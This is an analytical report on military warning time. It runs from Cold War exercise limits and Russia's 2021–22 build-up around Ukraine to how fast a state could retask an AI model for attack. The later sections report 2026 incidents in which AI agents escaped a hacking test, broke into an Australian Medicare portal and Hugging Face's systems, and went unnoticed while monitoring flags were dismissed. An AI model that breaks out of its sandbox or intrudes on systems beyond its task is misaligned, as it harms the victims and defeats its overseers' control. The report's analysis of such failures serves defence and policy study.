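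The agreement also did not cover readiness. It applied to activities in the field, so a state could fill its divisions with reservists and keep them in barracks, ready to move, without telling anyone. A state could also train many units separately without notice if each had fewer than 13,000 troops. Blackwill and Legro thought the Pact would do much of its training for a large mobilization this way. They wanted a lower threshold and more inspections to show more clearly how much each side was training, even if units that small posed little immediate threat.

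The most serious objection was that an aggressor could announce an exercise, follow every rule and attack from it. Darilek reports that some analysts thought this could work even if the attacker faced several inspections. Others thought it very unlikely because the risk of discovery was too high. The attacker would have to keep its forces close to the numbers and places it had announced, or risk someone noticing the difference. An exercise also needs far less ammunition and fuel than a war, although Blackwill and Legro warned that this difference is harder to see when the exercise is large. Observers could count tanks but were unlikely to learn whether an attack was planned, because they could not see the orders in the command post. A patient aggressor could also put a large exercise in the calendar every year and attack from one when it wanted to.

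### Proposals to limit exercises and readiness

Several governments and analysts concluded that states should agree not to hold large exercises, rather than just announce them. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban on exercises above 40,000 to 50,000 troops in 1979. In March 1989 East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria proposed a longer list of limits. Blackwill and Legro compared these proposals and an older Romanian one with the exercises the two alliances held.

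| Proposed limit | Effect on NATO | Effect on the Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise above 40,000 troops | Would shrink its main autumn exercises, one of which had 78,000 troops in 1987 | Small, because it seldom held any that large |
| At most two a year above 25,000 in each country | Would have cost it 7 of its 12 such exercises in 1987–88 | None in 1987–88 |
| At most three at once in each country, with 40,000 troops in all | Would end its habit of grouping exercises in the autumn | Small in peacetime |
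| No exercise longer than 15 days | Would disrupt reinforcement exercises, which could last a month | Small, because few ran that long |
| No manoeuvres near borders | Would affect 8 of its 18 main exercise areas | Small, because it trained less near the border |

They rejected all of these except perhaps a limit on size, which would make a Pact build-up easier to recognise. NATO was already planning smaller exercises and could simulate some of the rest on computers. They judged each limit by whether it helped NATO, and a Soviet analyst could have used the same figures to argue the opposite. In September 1988 NATO held five exercises in West Germany with about 240,000 soldiers in all. Soviet officers had as much reason to ask what those troops might do next as American officers had about the troops near Minsk.

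Davis wanted to limit readiness directly. Each side would keep enough ready divisions for an initial defence and hold the rest at a readiness so low that they would need a long time to prepare. He put the number of ready divisions at roughly 25 to 35 per side in Central Europe if the two sides were about equal. The sides would also limit ammunition and bridging equipment near the front. He wanted to restrict training even in small units such as battalions, because a state with trained small units could hold the larger exercises quickly. Unlike the Stockholm rules, such limits could lengthen an attacker's preparation time, and a state that exceeded them would give a clear warning.

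Such a limit could recreate the problem of 1914, because a frightened defender might exceed it too. To avoid this, Davis proposed letting both sides mobilize up to the defensive minimum even in a crisis, and treating only forces above it as a provocation. He admitted that governments would find readiness levels difficult to define and check. But he thought cheating would be hard to hide, since a state would have to take hundreds of thousands of people out of civilian jobs to fill its reserve divisions.

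NATO adopted some of these ideas in 1989, during talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe. It proposed that states give 42 days' notice before calling up 40,000 or more reservists, keep some of their tanks and guns in monitored storage, and hold no more than one exercise above 40,000 troops every two years. Negotiators dropped the proposals from the treaty of November 1990. Darilek says they ran out of time, and that the limits seemed less urgent as the Soviet threat receded. Governments had also found it easier to agree to give up weapons than to restrict how they used the forces they kept.

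## Russia's build-up around Ukraine: visible preparation, disputed intent

Russia spent about four months assembling the army that invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and other governments watched it do so. American and British intelligence concluded that Russia was going to attack. French and German intelligence and most of Ukraine's leaders saw much the same troops but doubted that it would, some of them until the last days. One reason was that Russia had assembled a force of similar size in the spring of 2021 and then sent much of it home.

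### The rules in force

By 2021 the Stockholm rules had grown into the Vienna Document 2011, a political agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). States still had to announce exercises 42 days ahead, but the thresholds were lower. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), states had to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks and invite observers to those with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The document mainly covered ground forces, so it did not apply to warships gathering in the Black Sea unless they were landing troops.

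The document also let states question "unusual and unscheduled" military activity, even if it was too small to announce. A worried state could ask for an explanation, and the other state had 48 hours to reply. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the first state could call a meeting with the other, and then a meeting of all the participating states. The participating states could recommend steps to calm the situation but could not order a state to withdraw its troops.

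The Vienna Document kept the exception for alert exercises, and Russia used it heavily. In 2013 Russia revived large unannounced readiness checks, and that July it called out about 160,000 troops in Siberia and the Far East. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next morning, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. This gave Ukraine's neighbours a recent example of an alert exercise that drew attention away from an attack.

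There was also reason to distrust the troop numbers Russia announced. Russia said its Zapad exercise of 2017 involved 12,700 troops, just below the level that would have required it to invite observers. NATO estimated 60,000 to 70,000, according to *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe* by Zellner, Remler and colleagues. The paper proposes new limits on deployments and exercises to prevent "rapid and covert concentrations of forces," but the proposal was designed for the Baltic region rather than Ukraine's borders.

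Attempts to reform the document failed. Russia proposed changes several times before 2014, but NATO members showed no interest. Later in the decade NATO members became willing to talk, but Russia refused. After the invasion, the PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could make its unannounced checks more transparent.

### The spring of 2021

On 30 March 2021 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Ruslan Khomchak, said Russia had 28 battalion tactical groups along the border and in occupied territory, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A battalion tactical group is a battalion with its own artillery and air defence, usually 600 to 900 soldiers.

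Ukraine started the Vienna Document procedure on 7 April, asking Russia for the location, dates and purpose of the activity and the forces involved, as the American diplomat Courtney Austrian (2021) told the OSCE. Russia denied conducting any such activity, according to Suspilne's *Russia refused to explain the increase in its troops*. Yet on 13 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said publicly that two armies and three airborne formations had moved towards the western borders. He called the move a readiness check and a response to NATO.

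Russia did not attend the first meeting, on 10 April, which 39 states joined. British diplomats noticed a member of the Russian delegation in the room at the second, four days later, although the UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3* records that Russia had said it would not engage in any meeting under the procedure.

On 22 April Shoigu announced that the check had succeeded and the troops would return to their bases by 1 May. Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk (2021), Ukraine's ambassador to the OSCE, put the force at 110,000 troops. He said that Russia had still not explained why it had sent so many, and that it apparently intended to leave a large amount of equipment near the border until the next Zapad exercise in September. Leaving tanks there would make the next build-up faster, because soldiers can travel by air or passenger train much faster than tanks can travel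 by rail.

On 13 April President Joe Biden telephoned Putin and proposed a summit, which they held in June. An observer could reasonably conclude that Russia had moved troops to frighten Ukraine and get Washington's attention, and that it had worked. But the same movements would also have served as a rehearsal, and observing the troops could not establish which explanation was right.

### From October 2021 to the invasion

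American intelligence noticed a second build-up in October. In early November Biden sent the director of the CIA, William Burns, to Moscow, where he told Putin's adviser Nikolai Patrushev that the United States knew about the invasion plans. Patrushev did not discuss them. According to Massicot (2023), Burns took Patrushev's manner to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted, and the Americans told Biden that Moscow had decided to invade.

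In December Russia published a draft treaty requiring NATO to stop expanding eastwards and to withdraw forces from Central and Eastern Europe. The United States formally rejected the central demand in January (Liechtenstein, 2022, *It Would Be A 'Strategic Catastrophe' If Russia Decided To Escalate*). The demands made it plausible to observers that the troops were there to threaten Ukraine and improve Russia's position in the negotiations, rather than to start a war.

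Russia also moved troops into Belarus, some of them from bases in the Far East, for an exercise called Allied Resolve. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. Russia said the exercise was below the thresholds that required notice and that its troops would go home afterwards. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops were staying, and on 24 February some of them advanced on Kyiv.

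| Date | Estimate of Russian forces | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | 28 battalion tactical groups | Ukraine |
| April 2021 | 110,000 troops | Ukraine |
| 30 January 2022 | About 100,000 | United States |
| 10 February 2022 | 85 battalion tactical groups | United States |
| 18 February 2022 | 169,000–190,000 | United States |

The last two estimates come from Michael Carpenter, the American ambassador to the OSCE, in *Ongoing Violations of International Law and Defiance of OSCE Principles and Commitments* (2022) and *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022). Part of the February increase may reflect wider counting, because the final figure included Russia's National Guard and the Russian-led separatist forces in eastern Ukraine. At the end of January 2022, less than four weeks before the invasion, the Russian force was apparently no larger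 than the April 2021 force, which had gone home.

In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), the historian Hew Strachan cites a newspaper report of 30 December 2021 that put 175,000 Russian troops on the border. That figure was probably a forecast reported as a count. American officials had said earlier in December that they expected the force to reach 175,000, but the American count a month after the report was only about 100,000.

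### What Russia told its neighbours

Ukraine used the procedure again on 11 February 2022. Russia sent a message a few hours after the 48-hour deadline. Suspilne reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry refused to treat it as a reply because it contained none of the requested information and Russia had marked it as falling outside the Vienna Document.

On 15 February, Russia declined to attend the meeting that Ukraine had called. Konstantin Gavrilov, its chief delegate at the Vienna talks on military security, told the state news agency TASS that day that the troop movements were "regular combat training" and did not require notification. His statement did not answer Ukraine's question, because the procedure also covered activities that did not require notification.

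Russia also said that day that some units were returning to their bases. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied that statements about withdrawals were not enough and called for a meeting of all the states, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The states met on 18 February without Russia. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) records that the meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes.

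Belarus was more forthcoming. On 14 February its defence minister agreed with his Ukrainian counterpart, Oleksii Reznikov, on confidence-building measures, including a visit by Reznikov to the Allied Resolve exercise. Akarinohon's *Vienna Document*, an online reference article, describes the deal and adds that Estonian officials had found an earlier Belarusian explanation "insufficient." This openness turned out to be worse for Ukraine than silence, because Russia was about to invade from Belarus.

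Russia's refusal to explain its troop concentration was weak evidence of bad intentions, because Russia had behaved in almost exactly the same way in April 2021 and had not invaded. Without that precedent, the refusal should in theory have been strong evidence. The pandemic had also weakened inspections, the other check, because many states had stopped hosting them in 2020. Through the procedure, 56 other governments did see that Russia would not explain itself, which may have helped them to respond together once the war began.

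### Who believed it

The United States and Britain were the first to be convinced that Russia would invade. On 18 February Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to do so. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that American officials had by then received intelligence that Russian commanders had orders to proceed.

General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that the Americans had been right about the invasion. French military intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other ways to bring down its government. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, had said in late January that he believed Russia had not yet decided to attack. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

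Ukrainian officials disagreed about what Russia would do. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, predicted in November that Russia would attack by the end of January or early February. But in late January Reznikov said that Russia had not yet formed a strike group capable of an invasion. On 28 January President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign reporters that he did not consider the situation more tense than before, and complained that foreign warnings were causing panic. Other Ukrainian leaders expected the fighting to be in the eastern Donbas region, where there had been fighting since 2014.

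Those who doubted that Russia would invade thought its force was too small to occupy a country of about 40 million people, so a sensible government would not try. They were right that the force was too small. Strachan observes that analysts who predicted a Russian victory correctly identified what Russia meant to do but ignored its shortage of men. According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two, so the United States secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel.

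The governments that were right about Russia's intentions overestimated its army, while France judged the difficulty of the invasion better but wrongly concluded that Russia would not attack. To infer intent from capability, an observer needs to know what the attacker believes about its own forces, and that belief may be quite wrong. If Burns understood Patrushev correctly, Moscow thought the invasion would be easy. Observers could not have learned this from an accurate count of Russian battalions, and a better estimate of how badly those battalions would fight would have made an invasion seem less likely.

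### Telling an attack from a threat

Troops near a border could be there to threaten or to attack, so analysts in early 2022 looked for preparations that a bluff would not require.

| Evidence | Was it posture? | Could it also fit a bluff? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more troops near the border | Yes | Easily, as in spring 2021 |
| Troops in Belarus within reach of Kyiv | Yes | Easily, since they threatened the capital |
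| Field hospitals and reported blood supplies | Yes | Less easily |
| National Guard units | Yes | Less easily, since they were useful mainly for controlling occupied towns |
| Invasion plans | No | Partly, since armies have plans they never use |
| Orders to commanders to proceed | No | Hardly, unless Russia had planted them |

American officials told reporters in late January that Russia had moved blood close to the border. Hospitals can store red blood cells for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to bring a large supply forward unless it expects many wounded soon. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Maliar, denied that Russia had done so. Even a confirmed shipment would not have proved intent, because moving blood takes few resources and Russia could have sent some as a bluff if it knew that Western analysts were watching for it.

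The strongest evidence of Russia's intent was intelligence about its plans, rather than its military posture. American officials have since described intelligence from the autumn of 2021 about a plan to attack from several directions, take Kyiv within days and remove Zelensky. Troop movements then mattered mainly because they matched the plan, which made them much better evidence than they would have been alone.

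Most allies did not have that advantage. The United States and Britain shared their conclusions and, as The Tribune reported, published maps, troop numbers and possible dates, but they protected many of their sources. Allies had to decide whether to trust two governments whose intelligence on Iraqi weapons had been badly wrong in 2003. Allies that did not trust them had to rely on satellite pictures of a build-up that might have been a bluff.

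Invented numbers can show how the spring build-up affected judgments of the second one. Suppose an observer in early 2021 thought Russia was equally likely to be a coercer, whose build-ups lead to war 5 per cent of the time, or an attacker, whose build-ups lead to war 60 per cent of the time. He would put the chance of war from the first build-up at 32.5 per cent. After that build-up ended peacefully, he should lower the chance that Russia was an attacker to about 30 per cent, and the chance of war from a second build-up to about 21 per cent.

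If he then learns of medical and other preparations that are ten times as likely before an attack as before a bluff, his estimate rises to 73 per cent. A second observer, who thinks an invasion would be ruinous for Russia and starts at 5 per cent, reaches only 34 per cent on the same evidence. The second observer has reasoned correctly, but a one-in-three chance of war still warrants preparation.

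### How Ukraine used the warning

Burns visited Moscow about 16 weeks before the invasion. Detection took a few weeks at most, so the warning was excellent by the standards of the Cold War estimates. The usable margin for Ukraine's general mobilization was still negative, because Zelensky ordered it on the day of the invasion and had begun calling up reservists only two days earlier. Leaders had used nearly all the warning time to decide, much as Betts would have predicted.

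Zelensky said in August 2022 that if he had told Ukrainians the previous autumn to prepare for war, the economy would have lost 7 billion dollars a month and people would have fled, leaving fewer to resist. Early mobilization might also have given Russia a pretext to attack. But mobilizing late weakened Ukraine's defence. Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, and his co-authors later estimated that Russian troops north of Kyiv at first outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1.

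Britain and Ukraine used some of the warning time to prepare. Britain began flying anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in mid-January, and Ukrainian commanders moved aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases shortly before the first missiles landed. These steps required less than a general mobilization, and a government could take them without being sure that war was coming.

Publishing the intelligence did not stop the invasion. RUSI noted the danger that false alarms would make later warnings less credible, and some American reports had named 16 February as a likely date, but no attack came that day. Publication probably did more to prepare Western governments to act together afterwards, because few of them could accept Russia's account of the war after reading its plan in advance.

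### Notification since the invasion

The Vienna Document is still formally in force. In February 2023 the Arms Control Association reported that states were continuing to exchange data electronically, but Western governments say that Russia has since stopped supplying its own. Russia has withdrawn from two related agreements. It left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory, in December 2021, during the build-up. In 2007 it had suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and it withdrew completely on 7 November 2023. NATO members then suspended their own participation.

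Belarus still uses the notification rules when it wants to. In September 2025 it invited foreign observers to its next Zapad exercise with Russia, and American officers attended. Belarus said about 7,000 troops were on its territory, while Putin said 100,000 were taking part across all the sites. Both figures may be true, since most of the sites were in Russia, but the observers saw only a small part of the exercise.

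European governments now talk about warning mostly in years. In February 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service estimated that if the fighting in Ukraine stopped or froze, Russia could rebuild its forces enough to fight a local war against one neighbour in about six months and a regional war around the Baltic Sea in about two years. It could be ready for a large war in Europe in about five years, if the United States stayed out. The estimate did not account for any NATO rearmament in the meantime. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, has said that NATO should be ready for an attack by 2029.

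These estimates of preparation time start from a ceasefire rather than from an order to attack. Once Russia had rebuilt its forces, the final deployment might take only weeks or months. A smaller attack could need even less time. In November 2025 Lieutenant General Alexander Sollfrank, who heads Germany's joint operations command, said that Russia already had enough forces for a limited attack on NATO territory as early as the next day.

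## How long it takes to turn an AI system to offensive use

Many of the tanks Russia used to invade Ukraine reached the border by rail, and other governments watched them arrive. A state that wants to attack with an AI system may have nothing comparable to move. The model may already be running in one of its data centres, where officials use it to draft reports, and the state could use the same model to break into an enemy's networks or pick targets for its missiles. How long the switch takes depends mostly on what the state has already prepared around the model.

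Turning an AI system to offensive use involves five steps. The times below are rough estimates for a state that has not prepared in advance, and some are based on little evidence.

| Step | Time if not done in advance | Best evidence | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions or safeguards | Minutes to hours for whoever holds the weights | Anthropic offers one set of weights with two sets of safeguards | The operator, and almost nobody else |
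| Train the model further for the task | Days to weeks | Very little in public | The operator, and perhaps the owner of the chips |
| Connect it to weapons, networks and classified data | Months | American military adoption in 2026 | Suppliers and many officials; in an open country, the press |
| Find chips to run many copies | Hours to days if the state takes them from other work; years if it has to build | The physical needs of data centres | Anyone with satellite pictures, for new buildings; only the operator and its displaced users, for reassigned chips |
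| Prepare access to a particular target | Days for a poorly protected system; months or years for a power grid | Accidents in 2026 and earlier attacks by human hackers | The target, if it notices |

A state's preparation time depends only on the steps it has not yet completed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the five steps take 1, 14, 120, 30 and 90 days. A state that starts from nothing and does them one after another needs 255 days. If it can do all five at once, it needs 120. A second state has already connected the model, set aside the chips and broken into its target's networks, so it needs 15 days. If it has also finished the training, it needs one day.

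All these figures describe the same model and the same attack. NATO's analysts had a similar difficulty when they assumed that the Warsaw Pact would start from its normal peacetime posture, but an army kept permanently ready for war would at least have looked different from one that wasn't. A state can finish most of the work on an AI system years before it has any plan to attack, and much of that work also serves ordinary purposes.

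### Changing safeguards and training

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help an attacker or a defender. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

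Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically hands certain risky requests to a weaker model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* adds that Anthropic describes these safeguards as a configuration it applies while the model is running, separately from the weights. The company can therefore change them without training a new model. Nobody has published a measured time for such a change, but it would probably take the holder of the weights no more than a few hours.

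A model with looser safeguards can still refuse requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to write code or operate a computer about as often as other recent Claude models, presumably because of its training. A state that wanted the model for such work might therefore also need the second step. Public evidence on how long that takes is poor. The computing may take only days, but a military would also have to collect examples of the task, which are often secret, and test the result.

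A state that rents an AI model, rather than holding the weights and setting the safeguards itself, needs the supplier's consent. Getting it can be slow and public, as the American military found in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and with fully autonomous lethal weapons. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes." According to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the talks broke down, the department declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

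A foreign observer could learn from newspaper coverage of this quarrel that the department did not want a supplier to limit how it used AI. That was weak evidence of any plan to attack, because a government that expected only to defend itself might want the same freedom. The department has since tried to avoid ever having such an argument in a crisis. In his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A military that gets its suppliers' permission in peacetime has already completed part of the first step.

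A rival's possession of a model with few safeguards is also weak evidence of hostile intent, because developers keep such models to test what a model can do without restrictions. During training, Anthropic makes a version without any safeguards. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were running in a test, without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers' versions.

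### Connecting models to military systems

In his strategy, Hegseth also ordered the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He wanted officials to treat obstacles as if the country were at war, including testing, contracting and authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs to run on a military network. One of his projects aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," which means everything up to striking the target.

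Adoption has been slower than the 30-day target. The department formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *US War Dept launches ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*. In June 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected ChatGPT to reach the military's AI platform in early July. It arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing but doesn't attribute the wait to any single cause. The release was only for unclassified work, such as planning and logistics. The 30-day target may be more realistic for updating a service that the military already uses than for introducing a new one.

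The department had broken with Anthropic by the end of February and had to replace the company's models on classified systems, which gives a better idea of the time needed there. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, had moved "months ago."

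So a military with a strong motive needed about six months for most of its classified work, and somewhat less for the part closest to combat. These times could underestimate the third step, because replacing a model in a system built to use one is easier than connecting a model for the first time. They could also be too long, because a government that expected war within weeks would probably waive some approvals. Michael had an interest in saying that the change had gone well, and nobody outside the department can check his figure of 90 per cent.

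The United States has already done much of this work. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vincent reports that the military uses commercial models to support real operations on its intelligence and warfighting networks. According to a Department of War notice (2026), more than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it.

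Those numbers may exaggerate how deep the connections go. One official told Vincent in September that it was impossible to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. With a commercial model at home, the same official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint conflicts with the department's count of agents, unless the official had less access than others or the department counts very simple tools as agents. Either way, a model that can direct drones requires much more work than an account on a platform, and that work is part of the preparation time.

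Outsiders can learn all this because American officials speak at conferences, companies announce contracts and judges hear lawsuits. A rival's analysts could use the same sources to work out roughly which models the American military has and the classification level of the networks they run on. They would learn much less about what the military uses the models for. Analysts studying a country without a free press might not even learn which models its army uses.

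### Finding chips

An attacker who wants thousands of copies of a model working on different targets at once needs far more inference compute than a few officers asking it questions, so physical limits still apply. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country builds up the capacity to run AI agents. The country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people, which take different amounts of time to acquire, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power. Many older data centres would need large upgrades to power and cool the newest equipment. The paper's model is a diagram of causes without measured delays, so it does not show how long any of this takes.

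New data centres are easy to see, and observers can estimate their size from satellite pictures, but they are poor evidence of intent. Companies are building them in large numbers to sell AI services, and almost none has anything to do with an attack. They are more like the railways of the 1890s, from which a neighbouring country could infer that it might get less warning in future.

Once a state has the chips, it can switch them from one job to another without any change that a satellite could photograph. After the incidents of mid-2026, OpenAI used about 7,000 chips to search its old records for similar cases, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Outsiders know this because the company told them. The building would have looked the same from above if OpenAI had used those chips to attack someone. Customers might notice a very large reassignment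 because their usual services would be slow or unavailable, but they would have no way of knowing why.

### Two accidents as tests of speed and detection

Preparing access to a target has been the slow part of most serious cyber operations. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that AI agents can do some of this work much faster. Both were accidents during testing at OpenAI, where no state was involved and nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

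On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened internal files, apparently within about an hour. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but on 8 July some got onto the internet. They searched for solutions to their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems.

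In the second case, only three days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the start of the break-in. That is far less than six months, but the targets were easier than a power company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found some of its users' passwords and keys exposed on the internet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated." Neither group of agents had to learn how to operate a substation or avoid discovery for months while waiting for an order. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get into weakly protected systems in hours or days, but we can infer little from them about how fast agents could prepare to shut down a power grid.

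They are more useful as evidence on detection delay.

| | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| Target knew that someone had broken in | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email | By 16 July |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Target knew who was responsible | 11 September | 20 July |
| Time from the start of the break-in until the target knew who was responsible | 84 days | 9 days |

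By the report's definitions, Hugging Face's warning time was negative. If preparation began when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, it took 3 days. Hugging Face needed 12 days from the same date to learn what had happened, so its warning time was 3 − 12 = −9 days. For the Medicare portal, warning time was about −84 days.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in by itself within five days but could not tell who had done it. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July because of the agents' activity inside its own network, and its staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, according to OpenAI, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left in an account on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials and that the same account appeared in its own investigation. The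 two companies solved the case by sharing what they had found, which a state that had attacked on purpose would not have done.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools flagged activity in the research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over. They resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI says that the people responsible for security had not understood the significance of what they saw.

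These dates come mainly from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not check how OpenAI later detected the attack. The most important date has outside support, because Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, several days before OpenAI said anything publicly.

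The victim did not detect the Medicare breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of agent runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, a day earlier than Australian documents do, possibly because of time zones. OpenAI then waited about a month before telling anyone in Australia.

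### From detection to decision

OpenAI's email alerting the Australian government arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, in a mailbox for security tips from the public, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Staff read it on Friday afternoon, began checking it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. They marked the incident as low impact, told the country's digital intelligence agency at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office heard about it on Saturday the 19th.

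The first important protective step therefore came about four days after someone read the warning, and the warning reached the head of government after eight days. The incident was minor and spanned a weekend, and the same officials would surely have moved faster in a crisis with a hostile state. But the first sign of a deliberate attack might also look minor and reach a junior employee.

Detection can become faster, at least for whoever runs the agents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company can also search its records of what its agents did, which amount to about 50 petabytes for the review of past incidents. An outside government has only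 the traces that agents leave in its own networks, and a state that meant to attack would keep its records secret.

The incidents also make it harder to infer an attacker's aim from an attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. American officials would then have had to decide within days whether they were looking at a failed test or a hostile government's first move, and the Chinese company itself might not have known.

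Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents were involved in security incidents affecting them. If agents regularly break into systems nobody sent them to, an intrusion becomes weaker evidence of a planned attack, just as a troop build-up does when exercises are frequent. A state that wanted to attack could also claim that its agents had escaped from a test, which would now be quite believable for a single intrusion.

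### Whether any window remains

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet come close to arguing that AI leaves a defender no time. They wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They think defence planning has always depended on developing defences as fast as scientific progress gives enemies new options. They argue that AI will speed up scientific progress faster than the development of defences can keep up.

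The main example is code-breaking. A small team of mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea, while AI agents could produce and test a thousand in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Almost all of those ideas would fail, but if checking them is cheap, the attacker needs only one to work. On the defender's side, the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

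The argument is about inventing new weapons, and retasking an existing model should be faster still. Drawing on its own accident, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyber operation needs continuous human direction, and to expect attackers to find and use weaknesses faster and in several places at once. If that is right, preparing the target, the last slow step, may be getting faster too.

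Others give reasons to think that months of work remain. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a country must wait for chips, electricity and trained staff before it can turn money into AI power. Maschmeyer described a trade-off between speed and effect in Russian cyber operations, which may also hold for AI agents, though perhaps in a milder form. An official who spoke to Vincent warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey."

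Generous and colleagues themselves supply evidence for this side. In November 2025 they complained that the American security establishment had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important tasks, because it lacked computing infrastructure and bought things too slowly. They contrasted this with China, where they said AI companies and the army work closely together. But six months later the American military had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so this obstacle seems to be getting smaller.

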